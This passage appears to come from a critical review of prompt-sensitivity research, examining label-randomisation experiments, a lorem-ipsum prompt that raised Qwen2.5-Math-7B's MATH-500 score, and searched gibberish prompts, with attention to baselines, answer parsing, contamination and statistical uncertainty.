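| Hate speech, forum posts | 89.5 | 80.5 | 87.7 | 64.0 | 14.0 |
| Hate speech about race | 32.2 | 78.2 | 78.2 | 55.2 | 22.1 |

On SST-2, examples with random labels are worse than no examples. With random labels as the control, the presence effect is −21.9 points and the content effect is +36.7. On RTE, correct examples add only one point, so random labels have little benefit to remove. Yoo and colleagues found more generally that label errors made little difference on tasks the model could hardly do. The average effect of label errors across many such tasks and a few like SST-2 will be small, even though the effect on SST-2 is large.

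Averaging can't be the whole explanation, though. Over 16 of the 17 datasets (the published row for the last one repeats another dataset's figures), the mean gap between correct and random labels for GPT-J is about 19 points, far above the 2.6 reported by Min and colleagues. Yoo and colleagues used direct scoring here, which leaves models more sensitive to wrong labels than channel scoring does. They also reported accuracy instead of macro-F1, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. Min and colleagues don't list SST-2 among their datasets. The small effect of labels was partly a product of these choices, any of which would look reasonable on its own.

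In the shuffled column, the labels keep their original proportions, whereas random labelling makes a rare class look common. On the forum posts, random labels scored 16.5 points lower than correct ones, but shuffled labels scored higher than correct ones, so the loss came from the changed proportions. On financial news, keeping the proportions removes roughly half of the 51-point loss. For hate speech about race, correct and shuffled labels gave exactly the same accuracy in all five runs, which suggests that GPT-J was giving the most common answer every time. SST-2 is the clearest evidence that the pairing of examples with labels matters, because shuffling still lowers the score by 26 points.

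### Flipped labels are a stronger test

Random labels have the same weakness as irrelevant instructions. A model that can learn from the pairs may score the same as one that can't, because both may rely on what they learned in pre-training.

Flipped labels, like misleading instructions, distinguish a model that relies on its prior knowledge from one that follows the examples. If every positive review in the prompt is labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive", the examples follow a consistent rule, the reverse of the usual one. When answers are scored against the usual labels, a model that relies on its prior knowledge stays well above 50%, and one that follows the examples falls well below.

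In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the example labels on six two-label tasks, with 16 examples per class. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Following the flipped labels perfectly would have given 9.7%. Small models' accuracy hardly changed, and the original GPT-3 dropped only to about chance. With two labels, flipping half of them is equivalent to assigning them at random, so the 2022 experiment corresponds to the half-flipped condition, where the examples support the correct labelling and its reverse equally.

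Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so the model could learn the task only from the input-label pairs. This reduced accuracy a lot in small models but only a little in large ones. On RTE, Google's PaLM performed around chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters but clearly above it at 540 billion.

Instruction tuning complicates the relation with size. PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31% with flipped labels, but Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version, never fell clearly below chance. Yet Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM when the labels were "foo" and "bar". So it could learn from the example pairs, but was less likely than PaLM to use "positive" to mean negative. A model's failure to follow flipped labels is therefore weak evidence that it can't learn from the pairs.

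### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separate two abilities that ordinary demonstrations mix together. In task recognition, the model works out from the examples which familiar task it faces and then applies what it already knows. In task learning, it picks up a new rule from the pairs. If only recognition is at work, the probability of a label $y$ for a new input $x$ satisfies

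$$p(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

The left side of the equation has the demonstrations as input-label pairs. The right side has the same inputs and labels as two separate collections, without showing which label belongs to which input. The equation means that removing the pairing changes nothing.

Random labels test whether a model recognizes a task, since it can't learn the task from randomly paired inputs and labels. To test whether a model learns the task from the examples, Pan and colleagues replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, removed all description of the task from the prompt, and randomly reassigned the new labels to classes for every test item. This kept the model from benefiting from a habit such as reading 0 as negative.

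They ran both tests on 16 datasets with three families of models. With random labels, accuracy was about 10 points above chance even for the smallest GPT-3 model (350 million parameters), and neither larger models nor more examples improved it much. With symbols as labels, accuracy rose steeply with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with correct ordinary labels. The accuracy gap between correct and random labels therefore grows with model size. Most of the earlier evidence came from models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, whose accuracy comes mostly from recognition.

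The largest GPT-3 model could learn symbols in this experiment but could not follow flipped labels in that of Wei and colleagues. These results are compatible because a symbol has no established meaning for the model to overcome. Pan and colleagues caution that what looks like learning might be an advanced form of recognition, in which the model connects the symbols with a concept it already has. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that recognition and learning compete during pre-training, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning.

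### Swapping explanations between examples

Demonstrations for reasoning tasks often consist of a question, an explanation and an answer. Deleting the explanations would also shorten the prompt, so a better-matched control moves each explanation to a different example. This keeps the prompt's words and length the same and changes only which explanation appears with each question and answer.

*Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (2022) did this with each part in turn:

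| Part moved to another example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 91.7 |
| Questions | 73.8 |
| Explanations | 43.8 |
| Answers | 17.0 |

The model clearly used the connections between the parts of each example. Swapping the questions keeps each explanation with its own answer and lowers performance the least. The other two swaps produce examples whose answers don't match their reasoning. A model that imitates them will give answers that don't follow from its own reasoning, so part of the drop in performance probably comes from imitating bad examples rather than from losing good ones.

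An explanation swapped in from another example is wrong for its question in several ways at once, so *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, a 2022 paper, uses invalid explanations that stay on topic. In a problem about the chocolates of Leah and her sister, the invalid explanation uses the question's numbers, 32 and 42, and each step follows from the last, but it subtracts where it shouldn't. Other controls remove relevance and coherence separately. Min and colleagues describe a similar contrast in later work by Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, who found that an explanation from another example hurt performance considerably, while wrong equations hurt it less than one might expect.

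Swapping sometimes does less harm. In *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024), prompts with three shuffled examples still outperformed prompts with no examples, and irrelevant or inaccurate statements in the explanations hurt performance more than shuffling did.

Damaging the examples may make no difference to newer models' accuracy because the examples weren't helping. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters worked mathematics problems, then shuffled all the words in them or replaced half or all of the words with "XXX". Accuracy mostly stayed about the same. But the models did as well or better with no examples, so there was no gain to attribute to either the presence of examples or their content. Earlier tests had shown a gain because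 the scoring program took the last number in the response, while models without examples put their answer in a box, as the prompt asked. When Cheng and colleagues scored the boxed answer instead, the gain disappeared. Some weaker and older models, such as Llama-2-7B, still benefited from the examples.

Examples can also change many of a model's answers while barely changing its score. On 1,319 school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B made 183 errors without examples and 182 with eight examples, but only 91 of the errors were on the same problems. With the examples, the model solved 92 problems it had previously got wrong and missed 91 it had previously got right. This rules out the idea that the model simply skipped the examples, but it doesn't prove that their content mattered, because gibberish of the same length might also have changed many answers.

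### Replications from 2025 and 2026

Random or shuffled labels can be fairly harmless when the task is familiar and the labels have their usual meanings. But newer tests contradict the broader claim that models don't use the pairing of inputs with labels. Most of these tests used open models of at most 72 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the leading closed models.

*When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) comes closest to the original result. It shuffled the labels of example recordings given to two audio models. The models still answered in the right format, and on tasks with two or four categories they seemed to take little from the examples beyond the label set and the format.

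*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) reproduced the random-label result on six models of up to 8 billion parameters. When all eight examples were labelled "cat", accuracy on descriptions of dogs fell to 12% or less in every model. With a mixture of nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those labels and less than 0.2% on "dog". They appear to treat the labels in the examples as the full list of permitted answers. Random labels leave that list intact, which is one reason they can look harmless. The all-"cat" result is less clearly a failure, since eight identical answers are fair evidence that the answer is always "cat". Three of the six models scored only 51% to 56% on the dog descriptions with balanced labels, so they were a poor test of random labels.

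Results with flipped labels depend on the number of examples and the task. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight examples from SST-2, and accuracy fell from 92.5% with correct labels to 47.4% with flipped ones. The paper concludes that small models cannot override the meaning of labels, citing an "override rate" of zero. But that rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and its opposite. With flipped labels, the model followed its prior knowledge about as often as it followed the examples. More examples might have led it to follow the flipped labels more often. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model did adopt flipped sentiment labels, though it needed many more examples than it did to adopt a persona. All the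 models in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) learned flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding a given text.

The number of classes also matters. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), on detecting illicit advertising, found that inverted or abstract labels worked about as well as real ones when there were two classes, but clearly worse when there were many. The distribution of errors can matter even more. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) reports that wrong labels lowered performance by 13.2 points more when they all pointed to the same rival class than when they were spread over several. Uniformly random labels spread their errors across classes, so they are a mild form of mislabelling.

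The clearest evidence against the broad claim that models ignore content comes from Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*. They asked models to sort political texts into categories, using written definitions, examples or both. When they attached the definitions to the wrong category names, Mistral-7B mostly kept to the names' original meanings. On news reports of protests, it did so in 55.8% of cases and followed the new definitions in 10.8%. When they changed only the labels on the example texts, the predictions moved towards the new labels.

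Mishra and colleagues chose the examples most similar to the text in question, whereas Min and colleagues had drawn theirs at random in 2022. This difference is important because the labels of similar examples are often the right answer. On the two tasks where such examples helped substantially, a simple vote among their labels, without a language model, achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement.

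## How did placeholder Latin raise a mathematics score by 19 points?

Putting 73 words of "lorem ipsum" in front of each question raised one model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 49.4% to 68.8%. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about training models with random rewards, reports this in an appendix. But 49.4% was a low score for this model, which does just as well on the bare question as it does with the Latin. The gain therefore doesn't show a large presence effect, even though the Latin has nothing to do with mathematics.

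### Five prompts

The model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, is a base model from 2024. It was trained to continue text, with an emphasis on mathematics, but not to follow instructions or hold a conversation. The benchmark, MATH-500, has 500 problems from the larger MATH benchmark, in subjects such as algebra and number theory. The model should put its final answer in `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame around a result, so that the scoring program can find it.

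Shao and colleagues compared five prompts. They wrote "Math Problem:" and the placeholder prompt themselves, and the default comes from Qwen's developers. The prompt with the instruction after the question comes from *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on base models, and the long instruction comes from a study of how to evaluate reasoning models.

| Prompt | System text | Text around the question | Accuracy (%) |
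|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within \boxed{}. | None | 49.4 |
| "Math Problem:" | You are a helpful Assistant. | "Math Problem:" before it | 55.8 |
| Instruction after the question | You are a helpful Assistant. | The default instruction, after it | 63.2 |
| Long instruction | The default instruction | Detailed rules for reasoning and for the last line, before it | 61.6 |
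| Placeholder | (blank in the published table) | Lorem ipsum, before it | 68.8 |

The model solved 97 more problems with the placeholder Latin than with the default prompt. Each score has a standard error of a little over 2 points, so the choice of problems can't explain a 19-point gap. The Latin's 5.6-point lead over the best real instruction is less certain. The standard error of that difference would be 3.0 points if the two scores were independent, and a paired test would require the results for each problem.

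Shao and colleagues made the placeholder Latin about as long as the long instruction, and the Latin scored 7.2 points higher, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. But the instruction may have been a weak comparison, because the printed version is garbled, with one sentence restarting partway through.

### How many answers the program could read

If a response that the program can't read counts as wrong, then

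$$\text{accuracy} = \text{parse rate} \times \text{accuracy among parsed answers}$$

Shao and colleagues published the first two quantities, and dividing one by the other gives the third:

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Parse rate (%) | Accuracy among parsed answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 49.4 | 78.9 | 62.6 |
| "Math Problem:" | 55.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 |
| Instruction after the question | 63.2 | 85.4 | 74.0 |
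| Long instruction | 61.6 | 93.1 | 66.2 |
| Placeholder | 68.8 | 84.1 | 81.8 |

The parse rate rose by only 5.2 points from the default prompt to the placeholder. The extra parsed answers would add 3.3 points to the score at the default's accuracy among parsed answers, or 4.3 at the placeholder's. The other 15 or 16 points come from higher accuracy among parsed answers. Format also doesn't explain how the prompts rank. The long instruction has the highest parse rate but only the third-highest accuracy, and "Math Problem:" has the lowest parse rate but still beats the default.

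The split is approximate because the parse rates probably come from a different number of responses than the accuracies do. A share of 500 responses must be a multiple of 0.2%, and four of the five parse rates aren't.

A bigger problem is that the second factor doesn't separate the model's ability from its formatting, because the parsed answers aren't a random sample of all the answers. Suppose a model boxes an answer to each of 100 problems and gets 60 right. A new prompt then makes it ramble without reaching an answer on 20 of the problems it used to get wrong. It still solves 60 problems, but its accuracy among parsed answers rises from 60% to 75%. Something like this could easily happen here, since Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math models are prone to repeating themselves, and a response that repeats itself until the length limit never reaches a final answer.

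The bias can also go the other way if the program failed to recognize correct answers in some unparsed responses, so the comparison depends heavily on what those responses contained. With the default prompt, 21.1% of responses were unparsed. If all of them were correct, the model's true accuracy would be 70.5%, which is higher than the placeholder's published score. If unparsed responses were right as often as parsed ones, the corrected scores would be 62.6% for the default prompt and 81.8% for the placeholder, leaving the gap almost unchanged.

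### Gains that are only a change of format

Rigid scoring has produced large false gains elsewhere. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, October 2026) compared base models with versions that other researchers had trained further by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained versions also score higher on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, which seems to show that they reason better in general. Lyu generated responses from both and scored them twice, first with extraction programs copied from public code and then with a single program that accepts a clearly stated answer either in a box or in the text.

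Training raised scores by an average of 22.5 points when the public programs graded the answers, and by 4.0 points when Lyu's program did. On this measure, 82% of the 22.5-point gain came from a change in where the models wrote their answers. The gap was also large for Qwen2.5-7B on 500 school science questions, where the gain was 30.6 points with a program that reads only boxed answers and 9.8 with Lyu's. On one of these questions, about a runner's average speed, the base and trained models both chose B. The base model wrote "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and the trained model put B in a box, so the box-reading program marked only the trained model right.

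Lyu's own program could have produced the result, so language models also read a sample of the responses, without being given the correct answer or the program's reading. By their readings, 77% of the gain came from format. The 82% figure covers only comparisons with a clear gain to split, and including every comparison with a non-zero gain lowers it to 75%. These figures come from four pairs of models, all with about 7 billion parameters. In a pair with 32 billion parameters, trained by a different method, almost none of the gain came from format.

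Changing the scoring method can also change which model looks best. Hua and colleagues, whose twelve prompts produced a wide range of scores for Gemma-2, also checked whether four open models kept the same order from one prompt to the next. On the school science benchmark, the average rank correlation between prompts (1 means an identical order) was 0.30 with probability-based scoring and 0.92 when a language model judged written answers. Part of this improvement may come from letting the models write an answer, which probability-based scoring does not do.

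On MATH, however, rule-based scoring was as stable as the judge, with correlations of 0.959 and 0.965. The scoring program for MATH simplifies expressions algebraically before comparing them, so it can recognise the same answer in different forms. Lyu's results for mathematics are similar. On MATH-500 and a set of school mathematics problems, 96% to 97% of the responses with a readable answer had a box, both before and after training, and programs that read only boxes showed almost no false gain.

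This makes it unlikely that many correct answers went uncounted under the default prompt in the Latin experiment. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was one of Lyu's base models, and Lyu's plainer prompt kept the model's default system text. If about 96% of readable answers were also in boxes under the default prompt of Shao and colleagues, only around 3% of all responses had an answer outside a box. Even if all of these were right, the default score would rise only from 49.4% to between 52% and 53%. Reading the stored responses with a second program would give an exact figure.

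Wording can also change which problems a model really gets right. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers that GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, gave to 50 MATH problems under all twelve prompts. On 68% of the problems, the answer was right every time or wrong every time. On the other 32%, whether the answer was right depended on the prompt, although the average score hardly changed from one prompt to another.

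### A low starting point

Three months before the Latin result, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave the same model the same 500 problems without any prompt at all. They removed the system text and also the chat template, the markers that show where each part of a conversation begins and ends. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 69.0%. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, repeated the comparison and found a rise from 50.6% to 72.2%. The placeholder's advantage depends heavily on which of these scores one chooses as the baseline:

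| Baseline | Source | Accuracy (%) | Placeholder minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default prompt | Shao and colleagues | 49.4 | +19.4 |
| Four demonstrations | Liu and colleagues | 61.6 | +7.2 |
| Instruction after the question | Shao and colleagues | 63.2 | +5.6 |
| Bare question | Liu and colleagues | 69.0 | −0.2 |
| Bare question | Wu and colleagues | 72.2 | −3.4 |

The three laboratories used different settings, but all got about 50% with the default prompt, so their other scores should be roughly comparable. Scores with the Latin were no higher than with the bare question.

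A base model hasn't been trained on conversations, so the chat template differs from the text it was trained on. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers trained it on questions followed directly by their answers, in which case a bare question would match its training data most closely. The conversation-trained version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, scored 82.2% with the template and 83.6% without it in tests by Wu and colleagues, so the large effect is specific to the base model.

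The template can't be the only cause, because Shao and colleagues appear to have kept it in all five conditions, and scores still ranged from 49.4% to 68.8%. The default prompt and the one from *SimpleRL-Zoo* contain the same sentence about reasoning step by step and boxing the answer. Moving that sentence from the system text to after the question, and putting "You are a helpful Assistant." in its place, raised the score by 13.8 points. This is more than two thirds of the gain from the placeholder text, and it required no nonsense. After reinforcement learning, the model reached similar scores with the default prompt, "Math Problem:" and the moved instruction, as one would expect if the earlier differences in score had little to do with ability.

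Other published scores for this model are higher too. *SimpleRL-Zoo* lists 63.6% on MATH-500 before any reinforcement learning. The developers' *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) gives 55.4% on the MATH benchmark, which is a different set of problems. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had reported starting scores well below the official ones. A baseline that is too low makes any change look more effective, including a new training method or a paragraph of Latin.

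### Was the default instruction still there?

The system text for the placeholder prompt is blank in the published table, but the model may still have received some. The chat template for Qwen2.5-Math inserts its default instruction when a conversation has no system text, as Shao and colleagues note for the long instruction, whose original version had none. If they also left it out for the placeholder, the model was still asked in plain English to reason step by step and box its answer.

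Neither the paper nor the README file of the *Spurious Rewards* code settles this. The README gives a command for running the standard evaluation but doesn't mention the placeholder. The 84.1% parse rate is little help either, because it may not require an instruction to box answers. "Math Problem:" had no such instruction, in its system text or anywhere else, and 72.1% of the responses to it could still be parsed. The model evidently boxes most of its answers without being told to.

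What the experiment measured depends on whether the default instruction was present alongside the Latin. If it was, the two conditions differ only in the Latin, and the 19.4 points are a presence effect. The instruction then served as scaffolding, and the result is compatible with the model understanding and using it. If the instruction was absent, the Latin replaced it, and the 19.4 points are a negative content effect, meaning the model did worse with a real instruction than with nonsense, which would be more surprising. Running the placeholder twice, once with the default system text and once with explicitly different system text, would show which it was.

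### Did the Latin make the model write Python?

A low baseline explains why there was room for a large gain, but not how the Latin produced it. One possibility is that it changed the model's method. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often answers a mathematics problem by writing a Python program and then making up the program's output, since it has no means of running it. With the default prompt, 65% of its responses contained Python. It got 60.9% of those right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. (The paper also prints 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.)

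Shao and colleagues tested whether more code would improve the score by making every response begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose to 64.4%, a gain of 15.0 points. The remaining 4.4-point gap to the placeholder is only about one and a half standard errors, so a switch to Python could be nearly the whole explanation. (The Spurious Rewards team describe the method differently in a blog post, where they add the sentence to the user's message instead of the start of the response.)

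This explanation is more plausible because the wording of a prompt can change the model's method. When Shao and colleagues changed the numbers in familiar problems, the model kept its accuracy, but when they retold the problems as a different story, it stopped writing code. In another experiment, they trained the model with a reward for putting any answer in a box, correct or not, and its score rose by 13.8 points. The gain disappeared when the reward also required a response without Python, so what looked like an effect of better formatting had depended on code.

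But they don't report how often the model wrote Python after reading the Latin, so the explanation remains untested. They measured code use elsewhere by counting the responses that contain the word "python", and the same count would work here. Testing other models would also help. The Python sentence raised the score of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 24.2 points, but lowered the scores of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6. If the Latin works by prompting the model to write code, it should also raise the first model's score and lower the other two.

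### Did the model already know the problems?

MATH-500 was public long before Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the model may have seen many of its problems in training, which is called contamination. Wu and colleagues gave the model the first 60% of each problem and let it continue. It reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of the problems and reached the correct answer for 53.6%, often without having seen what the question asked for. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems from 2025, Qwen's figures fell to 0% and 2%, so its MATH-500 results can't have come from guessing the rest of each problem.

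The chat template interferes with this recall, reducing the share of correct answers from partial problems from 53.6% to 20.2%. The Latin, like the bare question, might therefore make it easier for the model to retrieve memorised solutions. Wu and colleagues make a similar argument about random rewards, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also links the gains from those rewards to memorisation.

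Memorisation probably explains only part of the gain, because removing the template also helps on problems the model doesn't seem to have memorised. When given the first 60% of each of the 272 problems in Minerva Math, the model could complete only one. Removing the template raised its score on that set from 9.2% to 14.7% in Wu and colleagues' tests, and from 9.9% to 21.3% in Liu and colleagues' tests. Both gains are proportionally larger than the one on MATH-500. However, a model can have seen a problem without being able to recite it, so some Minerva Math problems may still have been in the training data. On LiveMathBench, the score rose only from 5% to 7%, but any prompt can have little visible effect on a model that solves so few problems.

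The memory and code explanations may also overlap. Among the correct answers to partial problems, Wu and colleagues found coherent solutions with Python code, and they suggest that the training data included benchmark problems together with worked solutions. A prompt that leads the model to write code could also lead it to recall those solutions.

Shao and colleagues also put the Latin in front of new problems from AIME 2025, a competition written after the model's training data ends. It has only 30 problems, and they warn against reading much into small differences there. Contamination also affects newer models from the same developer. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-14B-Base, released in 2025, reproduced the rest exactly in 43.6% of cases.

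### One placeholder among how many?

These explanations all concern a single passage of Latin. Shao and colleagues describe it as randomly picked placeholder text but add that the improvement "does not always happen for randomly picked prompts". The Spurious Rewards team call the passage "the spurious prompt we found" in their blog post. They don't say how many other texts they tried or how those scored.

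If the 68.8% came from the best of several placeholders, luck explains some of the score, but not much. Among ten equally good placeholders, the best would score about 3 points above the average by chance, and less if they all did well on the same problems, so chance can't account for a gain of 19 points. The number of placeholders that failed matters much more for whether the result applies to placeholder text in general. If nine passages out of ten left the score at 50%, this one probably has some feature that happens to suit Qwen2.5-Math-7B, such as its Latin vocabulary or the line break before the question. If most of them raised the score to between 60% and 70%, almost any text in that position would work, and the default prompt's lower score would need explaining.

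## Does searched gibberish prove that structure alone drives accuracy?

Batorski and colleagues searched for irrelevant prompts that improve accuracy. They had a language model write dozens of prompts and kept those that scored best. With the resulting gibberish, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% on GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark, compared with 41.1% for the best ordinary prompt they tried. They conclude that "structural constraints alone can drive broad behavioral shifts". The gain is probably real, but the result doesn't show that structure alone produced it, because the gibberish still contains instructions in plain English, and most of the ordinary prompts encouraged long answers in a test that cut off answers past a certain length.

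### From 24 candidates to one prompt

The main search is for readable prompts that have nothing to do with the task. A writer model (always Qwen3.5-27B) produces 24 candidate system texts. Its instructions forbid any mention of the task or its subject, and a word filter rejects candidates that break this rule. For mathematics, the filter rejects any prompt that contains "number", "fraction" or "compute".

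The program then scores the remaining prompts on some of the training questions and keeps the best five, and the writer model turns these into 24 new variations. These steps happen three times, with mostly new questions each time, so the search covers up to 96 prompts. The program then scores the best few on separate validation questions and runs only the top scorer on the test questions, which the search doesn't use.

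Batorski and colleagues ran this on four models and seven benchmarks. The benchmarks include GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MedQA (medical exam questions) and MuSR (murder mysteries), along with MATH-500, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. For comparison, they used seven generic prompts from earlier papers, such as "Let's think step by step", and PromptWizard, a program that optimises a prompt with full knowledge of the task. These are the average accuracies over the seven benchmarks, in per cent:

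| Model | Best generic prompt | PromptWizard | Readable prompt, one per benchmark | Readable prompt, one for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8 | 39.6 | 42.7 | 41.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.9 | 34.1 | 37.7 | 34.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4 | 58.1 | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 60.1 | 68.0 | 73.2 | 73.3 |

The two small models gain nothing over the best generic prompt, but the largest model gains 13 points. On MMLU-Pro, it scores 67.1% with the readable prompt, 60.2% with PromptWizard's and 48.8% with the best generic one. These scores are consistent with a test of 800 questions, which is enough to rule out luck.

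Some of the winning prompts look irrelevant to the task. For MATH-500, the one found for Qwen3.5-27B asks for a description of a scribe who copies a forbidden text by candlelight. It scored 46.0%, compared with 34.0% for the best generic prompt, so a prompt doesn't have to describe the task to outperform the generic ones.

The winning prompts often fail on other tasks. OLMo-3-7B scores 89.7% on GSM8K with the prompt found for GSM8K and 84.8% with the one found for MATH-500, but only 14.2% with the one found for MedQA. Batorski and colleagues infer that each prompt works through a peculiarity of one model on one benchmark. But the 14.2% may simply result from a mismatch in answer format, because every multiple-choice prompt they print ends by asking for a letter or an option, and the answer to a GSM8K problem is a number.

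Moving a prompt to a different model, with nothing else changed, often loses little accuracy. On GSM8K, Llama-3.2-1B scores 36.5% with the prompt found for OLMo and 38.7% with its own. Qwen3.5-0.8B is the clearest exception, scoring 37.8% instead of 53.2%. Optimised prompts can transfer much worse. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, Marchenko and Somov (2026) found four prompts that significantly improved Gemma 3 12B on the group of texts it had handled worst. None of these gains held on either of two other models, and some became significant losses.

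### Gibberish with three goals

To test whether the prompts had to make sense, Batorski and colleagues repeated the search on GPQA with prompts made mostly of nonsense strings. They searched separately for prompts that would make the model answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or always choose option A. The "plain prompt" in the table is the best generic prompt for the first goal. For the second and third goals, it is a direct command, "Pick the most incorrect answer" and "Always pick the first answer" respectively. The figures are the percentage of answers that met the goal.

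| Goal | Model | Plain prompt | Readable searched prompt | Gibberish searched prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.7 | 32.2 | 29.3 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0 | 31.9 | 29.3 |
| | OLMo-3-7B | 34.4 | 33.3 | 35.6 |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Wrong answer | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 75.7 | 81.5 | 81.9 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 81.1 | 79.3 | 82.6 |
| | OLMo-3-7B | 79.0 | 79.3 | 76.3 |
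| | Qwen3.5-27B | 71.1 | 72.2 | 63.3 |
| Option A | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 51.1 | 68.2 | 63.0 |
| | Llama-3.2-1B | 63.3 | 63.9 | 38.2 |
| | OLMo-3-7B | 71.1 | 69.7 | 52.6 |
| | Qwen3.5-27B | 92.2 | 99.7 | 56.7 |

Two of the plain-prompt figures differ from the published table for this experiment, which lists 28.9 for Llama and 25.6 for OLMo. The table's caption describes the column as the highest score among all the generic prompts, but all four numbers come from Step-Back prompting, which asks for a general principle before the answer. Step-Back was the best generic prompt only for the two Qwen models. In the main results, Llama reaches 40.0% with one generic prompt and OLMo reaches 34.4% with another. With these corrected figures, gibberish scores 10.7 points below the best plain prompt on Llama instead of 0.4 above it, and its lead on OLMo shrinks from 10 points to about one. Qwen3.5-27B is then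 the only model with a clear gain.

Batorski and colleagues write that gibberish "matches or exceeds" readable prompts for right and wrong answers. But gibberish scores higher in four of those eight rows and lower in the other four, including 9 points lower for the largest model's wrong answers.

The wrong-answer rows are also weak evidence of steering. Blind guessing among four options is wrong 75% of the time, but Qwen3.5-27B was wrong only 63.3% of the time with gibberish designed to make it fail. That is within the range for the seven generic prompts, which ask for right answers and produced error rates between 58.9% and 66.7%. The small models were wrong about 82% of the time with the gibberish, a little above the guessing rate. However, the gibberish prompt that the paper prints for this goal ends with "Final answer: [X]". If a model copies the X instead of choosing an option, and the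 scoring program counts that as incorrect, the copying would look like steering.

### Ninety questions

Small differences in this table mean very little because the test was short. The single-run GPQA scores are all multiples of 1.11 points, or one question in 90. This fits the data split, because Batorski and colleagues set aside 20% of any benchmark without an official training set, and 20% of the 448 questions in the main GPQA set is about 90. With 90 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 5 points.

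Averaged over three runs, Qwen3.5-27B scored 54.44% with readable prompts and 55.19% with gibberish, or 147 and 149 correct answers out of 270. The published margins of ±1.93 and ±0.64 points make these scores look much more precise than they are, because they measure only the variation among the three runs. All the runs appear to have used the same 90 questions, so averaging them can't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. The true gap could be several points in either direction, so the results can't establish that the two kinds of prompt are equally good.

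The 14-point gap between gibberish and the best plain prompt is more convincing. It would be 1.9 standard errors if the two scores were independent. But both scores come from the same questions, so the right calculation depends on how many answers changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. The gap would be 2.8 standard errors if gibberish gained 18 questions and lost 5, or 2.2 if it gained 25 and lost 12. The gain is likely to be real in either case, but its size is quite uncertain.

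The other three models score too close to chance for us to learn much from them, and the best score in a list is especially misleading near chance. In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Yauney and Mimno (2024) propose comparing the best of several prompts with the best of the same number of random guessers. On 100 yes-or-no questions, the best of ten guessers scores 57.5% on average. Yauney and Mimno tried up to 200 sets of demonstrations on each of 16 tasks, with six models of about 7 billion parameters. More than a fifth of the best results that beat the usual chance level did not beat the best random guesser.

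The best generic prompts were chosen from a list of seven by their scores on the 90 GPQA test questions, so a fairer baseline for them is the best score among seven random guessers, about 31%. OLMo's 34.4% is only about 3 points above that. The gibberish prompts don't need this adjustment because the search chose them using other questions. Yauney and Mimno make the same point about held-out tests in general.

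### The English left in the gibberish

The gibberish prompt printed for the accuracy goal begins "b9#yk-w3. n%r'1z. Halt. Pick the mark." It later includes "No extra text", "Stop now", "One char" and "Do not write more" among more nonsense strings. The last line is a request for the final answer and only the option letter. A reader who skipped every nonsense string would still know to choose one option, give its letter and write nothing else.

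Batorski and colleagues included this scaffolding deliberately. They instructed the writer model to preserve the English needed for "direct answering, letter selection, restraint, and the final output format". They also listed all-gibberish prompts among the bad directions to avoid, because they expected a model given such a prompt to fail the task.

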